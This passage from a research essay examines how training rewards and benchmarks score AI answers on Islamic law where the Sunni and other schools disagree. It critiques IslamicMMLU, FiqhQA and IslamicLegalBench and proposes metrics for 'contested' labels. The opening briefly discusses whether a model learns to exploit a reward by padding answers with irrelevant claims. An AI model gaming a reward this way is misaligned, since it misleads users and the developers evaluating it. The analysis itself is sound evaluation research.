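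The evidence so far indicates that the reward gives credit for padding, but not that it taught the model to pad. Supported but irrelevant claims fell from an average of about 1.4 per biography before training to about 1.1 after. The researchers ran only about a tenth of the original training, though, and a model might exploit the reward more with more training.

Subtracting credit for errors is a partial remedy. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compares two ways to score medical answers during training. When the score could only add credit, the models earned higher training rewards but averaged 49.26 on medical tests. When it also subtracted credit for incorrect content, training rewards were lower, but the average rose to 51.51 and the answers were shorter. Subtracting credit discourages padding with doubtful claims, but it would not penalize the 19 reports about group prayer, because they are all true.

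A relevance filter would remove many of them, but it could also remove rulings that the user needs. In the audit, annotators agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but on only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant. A filter might easily remove the Maliki ruling as unnecessary detail if the answer has already given the Hanbali one. A simpler rule would credit at most one ruling per school on the user's question.

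### Rewarding what an answer should include

All three rewards score only what the model has written, so leaving out a ruling is often safe. Some training methods encourage omission more directly. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) score each step of a model's reasoning by the share of its claims that VeriScore supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or toning down anything that came from a low-scoring step, and the model learns from the rewritten answers. In a sample of 1,000, the rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.79% to 79.80%. A reasoning step consisting of the two bare rulings would score zero, and GPT-5 would remove the rulings or make them vaguer. It could repair them by naming the school only if the original answer had named it somewhere, because the rewriting may not add information.

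A checklist would penalise omissions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of verified facts for each question and rewards the share that an answer states correctly. If the list contains the eight undisputed claims and the two attributed Hanbali rulings, an answer that omits the rulings scores 8/10 and one that includes them scores 10/10. This reverses the precision score's result, so a reward that combines the two would favour attribution by a clear margin instead of by 0.020.

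Li and colleagues build their lists from claims that the original model makes and that Wikipedia supports. They leave claims labelled NEI off the list and out of the training data for a second model, which estimates whether claims are true. An answer can therefore omit a school's ruling without losing credit if Wikipedia does not cover it. For religious questions, a developer should write the list from the schools' own books. The list needs the ruling of the user's school if the user has named it, and may need the rulings of all four schools otherwise. The program that compares the answer with the list should also require the school's name, or an answer could get credit for a ruling without saying which school holds it.

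## How benchmarks score answers when schools differ

A list of each school's rulings could also serve as the answer key for a benchmark. Three recent benchmarks of Islamic law contain parts of such a key. None of them gives a model credit for answering that the schools differ when the question doesn't specify a school.

### IslamicMMLU and the forced choice

Abdelaal and colleagues built the law questions in IslamicMMLU from one encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools. Language models extracted 2,163 rulings from it and turned them into 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University reviewed 213 of the questions and approved 207. The professor rejected three outright, two of which assigned a ruling to the wrong school.

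A school is named in 820 of the questions, including the one about the Shafi'i position on congregational prayer. The wrong options include other schools' rulings, so these questions test whether a model can match a ruling to its school, and a model that gives the Hanbali ruling as the Shafi'i one rightly loses points.

Another 800 questions name no school. Their four options are the four schools' rulings, unlabeled. All four are valid, so the researchers left these questions out of the accuracy score and counted how often each model chose each school's ruling. They expected a model without a preference to choose each one about 25% of the time.

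Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026. On the 3,200 law questions with a right answer, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 89.1%, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 45.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94.6% on the Qur'an but 72.7% on law. On the questions that didn't specify a school, Gemini 3 Flash split its choices almost evenly among the schools, GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and the Arabic-focused models chose the Hanafi ruling 32–33% of the time. They suggest that training data from the Gulf explains the Hanafi preference. This is puzzling, since the Hanafi school is strongest in South and Central Asia.

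The significance tests are inconsistent with these percentages. The researchers used chi-squared to measure how far each model's choices departed from 200 per school. They squared the difference between each school's count and 200, divided by 200, and added the four results. Because they tested 26 models, they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a chi-squared of about 14.9, and report that only Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded it, at 16.06.

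But 35.6% of 800 is 285 Hanbali choices. GPT-5.1's chi-squared would then be at least about 48, the value if it had divided the rest equally among the other schools. A Hanafi share of 32% gives at least 20.9. Claude Opus 4.5's value of 16.06 means that it chose its favourite school at most 31.1% of the time, a weaker preference than the ones that supposedly failed the test.

The figures would be compatible if GPT-5.1's share came from fewer than about 250 answers. Other results also hint that the researchers scored only some of the answers. IslamicMMLU has 780 questions comparing the schools, but 25 of the 26 models' published scores on these questions are multiples of 1/35, as if the researchers had scored only 35 of them. Until they release the counts, it is safer to treat the school preferences as rough estimates.

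The format is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The prompt requires the model to select "the correct answer" and reply with only a letter, which rules out replying that the schools differ, although that would often be the best answer. An even split between schools can also be unfair to users. A model that picked a school at random for each question would look perfectly balanced, but it would give a Maliki user the Maliki ruling on one question in four, without identifying the school.

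The 25% baseline is also doubtful. One sample question is whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. The Hanafi answer is that the marriage is valid, and the other three answers are that it is invalid or void, in different words. A model with no preference among the schools that picks at random between "valid" and "invalid" would choose the Hanafi answer half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, which would look like a strong Hanafi bias.

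### FiqhQA and abstention

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiqhQA, which has a separate answer for each school. It contains 120 questions, mostly about worship, each with four answers in both Arabic and English, for a total of 960 answers. The rulings come from a Kuwaiti legal encyclopedia. The sample record, which is very nearly a row of verdicts v(c, p), covers whether to perform the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Hanafi and Maliki answers say that the law does not prescribe it, the Shafi'i and Hanbali answers say that it does, and a separate field records that the schools disagree.

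The prompts always name a school, however, so the test measures attribution and doesn't show whether a model notices a dispute. GPT-4o did best in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct, and tied for first in Arabic with Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, at 28%. In English it got 56% of Hanafi rulings fully right but only 37% of Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect the web has more Hanafi material. They also say their team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries, so the Hanafi part of the answer key may have fewer errors.

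They then asked the three best models 48 questions in each language and told them to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer 90% of the Arabic questions and got about 1% wrong. GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45% wrong. GPT-4o declined 38% of the Arabic questions under a stricter prompt but still got 30% wrong.

Abstention of this kind corresponds to NEI, not to "contested". A model that answers "I don't know" lacks the school's ruling, but to answer "the schools differ" it would need the rulings of at least two schools. A benchmark that counted both answers as abstention would not capture this difference.

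FiqhQA's marking can also penalize answers that mention other schools. The judge, GPT-4o, gave 3 for an answer with the same meaning as the reference and 2 for partial agreement. Relevant additional information could reduce a 3 to a 2, so an answer that correctly gave the Hanbali ruling and added that Hanafis disagree might lose a mark. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that such answers arguably deserve full marks.

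Abdelaal and colleagues criticise FiqhQA because a single language model generated its answers, which risks circular evaluation. GPT-4o wrote the question-answer pairs, translated them and judged the results, and it then came first among the models tested. But people had extracted the rulings from the encyclopedia and checked what GPT-4o wrote, so it did not invent the doctrine. It may still prefer its own phrasing when judging. On a checked sample, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators almost as closely as they agreed with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 against 0.82 in English, and 0.68 against 0.69 in Arabic). IslamicMMLU is open to a similar objection, since OpenAI's models extracted its rulings and GPT-5.1 wrote candidate questions for a test it later took. GPT-5.1 came eighth on law, so any advantage was small.

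### When a real ruling counts as a hallucination

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers more schools: the four Sunni schools, the Zahiri school, and the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shi'i Islam. Its 718 items come from 38 legal texts. Most questions are about a particular book, and the prompt includes the book's author and school, so a single reference answer is usually reasonable.

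Only five items require a comparison across schools, so one answer changes the category score by 20 percentage points. Models scored from 0% to 80%. The sample question for this category contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, who belonged to the same school.

A judge model gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partly correct one, 0 for an incorrect one and −1 for a refusal. Elmahjub and colleagues call refusal "relatively positive behavior", but it scores lower than an incorrect answer. This doesn't distort their results, which report the share of each outcome separately. A developer who averaged the scores or used them as a reward, however, would favor wrong answers over refusals. A model that answers five of ten questions correctly and five incorrectly averages 1.0, while one that answers five correctly and declines the other five averages 0.5.

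GPT-5 had the best overall result, with 67.65% of answers correct and 21.25% flagged as hallucinations. The judge assigns this flag solely by comparing each answer with the reference answer. It flags every incorrect answer, and any partly correct answer that contains invented or misattributed material. An answer that gives a real ruling from another school can therefore be flagged as a hallucination.

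A similar case involved *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give Abu Hanifa's conditions for it according to a manual by the Hanafi jurist al-Quduri. Its answer included a specified place of delivery, which Elmahjub and colleagues marked as hallucinated because it was not among the six conditions in the reference. However, SeekersGuidance's *What Are the Conditions and Contemporary Applications of a “Salam” Sale?* lists the place of delivery as one of seven Shafi'i conditions. Jurists do teach this condition, though the model may have attributed it to the wrong one.

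The model may even have been right. According to islam.wiki, an unsigned reference site, al-Quduri himself requires the parties to agree on the place. That is weak evidence but a good reason to check the manual again.

The rules on payment give a clearer case. Rahman and Amanullah (2020) explain in *Articles of the Mejelle on Salam Contract* that Hanafis require the buyer to pay during the contracting session, while Malikis allow a delay of two or three days. Scoring the Maliki rule 0 is fair if the question asks for the Hanafi rule, but unfair if the question names no school and the reference answer happens to be Hanafi. Calling the answer a "hallucination" is misleading in both cases, because a model that mixes up schools needs a different fix from one that invents law.

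Elmahjub and colleagues acknowledge that some questions have several valid answers across schools and say that their framework only partly accommodates this. Two experts agreed fairly well on which answers to flag as hallucinations (Cohen's kappa 0.72), but both graded against the same references, so their agreement does not show that the references were complete. Every incorrect answer should also be flagged as a hallucination, but some of the published figures are inconsistent with this rule. On questions about legal maxims, Grok-4 with sample answers in its prompt was incorrect 17.65% of the time, yet none of its answers were recorded as hallucinations.

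A single reference answer can fail even when schools don't disagree. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, August 2026) describes a system that decides whether an answer is hallucinated and picks the verified answer from six options. It labelled 93.5% of answers correctly and picked the right option 89.5% of the time. One of its apparent mistakes was to accept 2:185 as the Qur'anic verse that makes fasting obligatory. The reference answer was 2:183, but 2:185 also commands fasting in Ramadan.

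Ziani considers the second verse defensible and recommends either accepting several references or asking a more specific question. The label "contested" would be wrong here because someone can accept both verses as evidence for the same duty. Ziani does not report how many errors were of this kind.

The same work shows how such problems could spread into training. Ziani taught the system to recognize hallucinations by using wrong options from multiple-choice tests as examples of hallucinated answers. This works well for dates and names. But many options marked wrong in IslamicMMLU are correct rulings from other schools, and if a developer reused them without the school's name, a detector would learn to reject valid rulings.

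Open-ended questions avoid the forced choice, though their wording can reveal the answer. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) put 50 such questions to six AI systems and based its conclusions on the five sets of five questions that had complete responses. The systems did worse where schools differ than where scholars broadly agree. One question was "Is music allowed in Islam? Explain different opinions," which makes the dispute hard for a model to miss.

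### A test for the proposed labels

A test of the labels "contested" and "attributed-correct" should keep a verdict for every school and ask about each ruling in several ways. The item below adapts FiqhQA's record on the funeral prayer.

| Part of the item | Example |
|---|---|
| Content | Performing the funeral prayer for an absent person is prescribed |
| Reference verdicts | Hanafi: refuted; Maliki: refuted; Shafi'i: supported; Hanbali: supported |
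| Evidence | A passage from each school's own books |
| Claim with no school | Contested |
| Claim attributed to the Shafi'i school | Attributed-correct |
| Claim attributed to the Maliki school | Attributed-incorrect |
| Open question for an answering model | "My uncle died abroad. Should we hold a funeral prayer for him here?" |

This ruling appears to meet the criteria for a real dispute. The schools agree that the Prophet performed the funeral prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away. Hanafis and Malikis consider this a privilege specific to the Prophet, while Shafi'is and Hanbalis follow it as a precedent.

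For each school, two jurists trained in it should record its verdict from its books, without seeing each other's answers or the other schools' verdicts. If they disagree, a third should decide whether one has misread a text or the school is divided. A divided school needs separate entries for its main ruling and its minority view. A panel with a member from each school can then judge whether the schools would still disagree if they agreed on the facts.

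About half the items in a benchmark should involve no dispute between schools. These should include rulings that every school accepts, rulings that every school rejects, conflicts between sources over dates or figures, and questions with several compatible answers, like the one about fasting. Without such items, nobody could distinguish a verifier that recognises disputes from one that labels every item disputed.

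If the user doesn't name a school, a grader should check whether the answer mentions the disagreement and reports each school's ruling correctly. If the user names one, that school's ruling is enough, and the grader shouldn't deduct points for accurate information about the others. Graders should count refusals separately.

The test needs at least three scores:

- Attribution accuracy is the share of attributed claims that receive the right verdict. It should appear separately for each school, because an average can hide a weak result on Maliki law behind a strong one on Hanafi law.
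- The missed-dispute rate is the share of contested claims that receive any other label.
- The false-dispute rate is the share of all other unattributed claims that the verifier labels "contested".

Overall accuracy cannot replace these scores. The invented results below cover 1,000 claims that name no school. Of these, 50 are contested, a proportion similar to that of conflicting claims in AVeriTeC.

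| Correct label | Labelled supported | Labelled refuted | Labelled NEI | Labelled contested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 480 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 500 |
| Refuted | 14 | 330 | 6 | 0 | 350 |
| NEI | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Contested | 30 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 50 |

The verifier labels 480 + 330 + 90 = 900 claims correctly, an accuracy of 90.0%. It misses all 50 disputes, and in 48 of them its label favors one side.

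Suppose a second verifier gives the same labels as the first, except that it finds 40 of the 50 disputes and wrongly labels 60 other claims "contested", all of which the first verifier had right. Its accuracy is lower, at 88.0%, although its missed-dispute rate is 20% instead of 100%. Its false-dispute rate is only 6.3% (60 out of 950), but because disputes are rare in this test, 60 of its 100 "contested" labels are wrong. A developer who shows the labels to users might reasonably want fewer false alarms, even if that means missing more disputes.

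If contested claims made up half the test and the error rates stayed the same, the first verifier's accuracy would fall to 47.4% and the second's would be 84.2%, reversing their ranking. The missed-dispute and false-dispute rates are the same in both versions of the test, so they are better figures to compare across benchmarks.

### Answering "contested" to everything

A model that calls every claim contested has a missed-dispute rate of zero. It would get full marks on a test made only of disputed questions, like IslamicMMLU's 800, but its accuracy on the 1,000 claims above would be 5% and its false-dispute rate 100%.

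Developers can combine the two rates by averaging them and subtracting the result from 1. A verifier that never outputs "contested" and one that always does both score 0.5, while the second verifier above scores 0.868. Developers should still publish the separate rates, because the two errors harm users differently. A missed dispute can present one school's law as everyone's, while a false dispute can make a fringe opinion look respectable, especially if every school rejects it. Developers should therefore count false disputes over unanimously rejected rulings separately.

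A stricter remedy gives credit for "contested" only when the verifier also returns the right verdict for every school. With four schools, 14 combinations of verdicts count as contested, so a verifier that guessed among them at random would be right about 7% of the time. Similarly, an answering model that opened every reply with "scholars differ" would get credit only if it also said who differs and how.

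### Cost and the choice of schools

A benchmark with more contested items measures a verifier's miss rate more precisely. If a verifier misses 20% of 50 disputes, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 11% to 33%. With 200 disputes, it narrows to about 15% to 26%.

If two jurists from each of four schools judged 400 rulings, half of them contested, the test would need 3,200 verdicts. At ten minutes each, that is about 533 hours of expert work, not counting the time to resolve disagreements. Using the Amman Message's eight schools would double the hours. By comparison, one professor reviewed 213 questions for IslamicMMLU, and two experts graded 140 answers for IslamicLegalBench.

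Language models could draft the verdicts for jurists to check, and FiqhQA's 120 questions would be a useful start. But a busy reviewer might approve a draft that is plausible but wrong. The developer could have jurists write a random tenth of the verdicts without seeing a draft, then compare the two sets. If they differed much, the savings would not justify using the drafts.

Some schools are harder to cover than others. IslamicMMLU and FiqhQA leave out Shi'i law. Elmahjub and colleagues include it but found fewer machine-readable Shi'i and Zahiri texts, and only two of their 38 books are Zahiri. A test that required equal numbers of books from every school would be very small or impossible to build.

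The correct answers also depend on which schools are listed, as the label for temporary marriage did. The benchmark should store each school's verdict and calculate "contested" from whichever list a developer chooses, and every score should be published with the list used. Adding a school later would mean collecting its verdicts and reviewing the disputes it creates, but the existing verdicts could stay the same.
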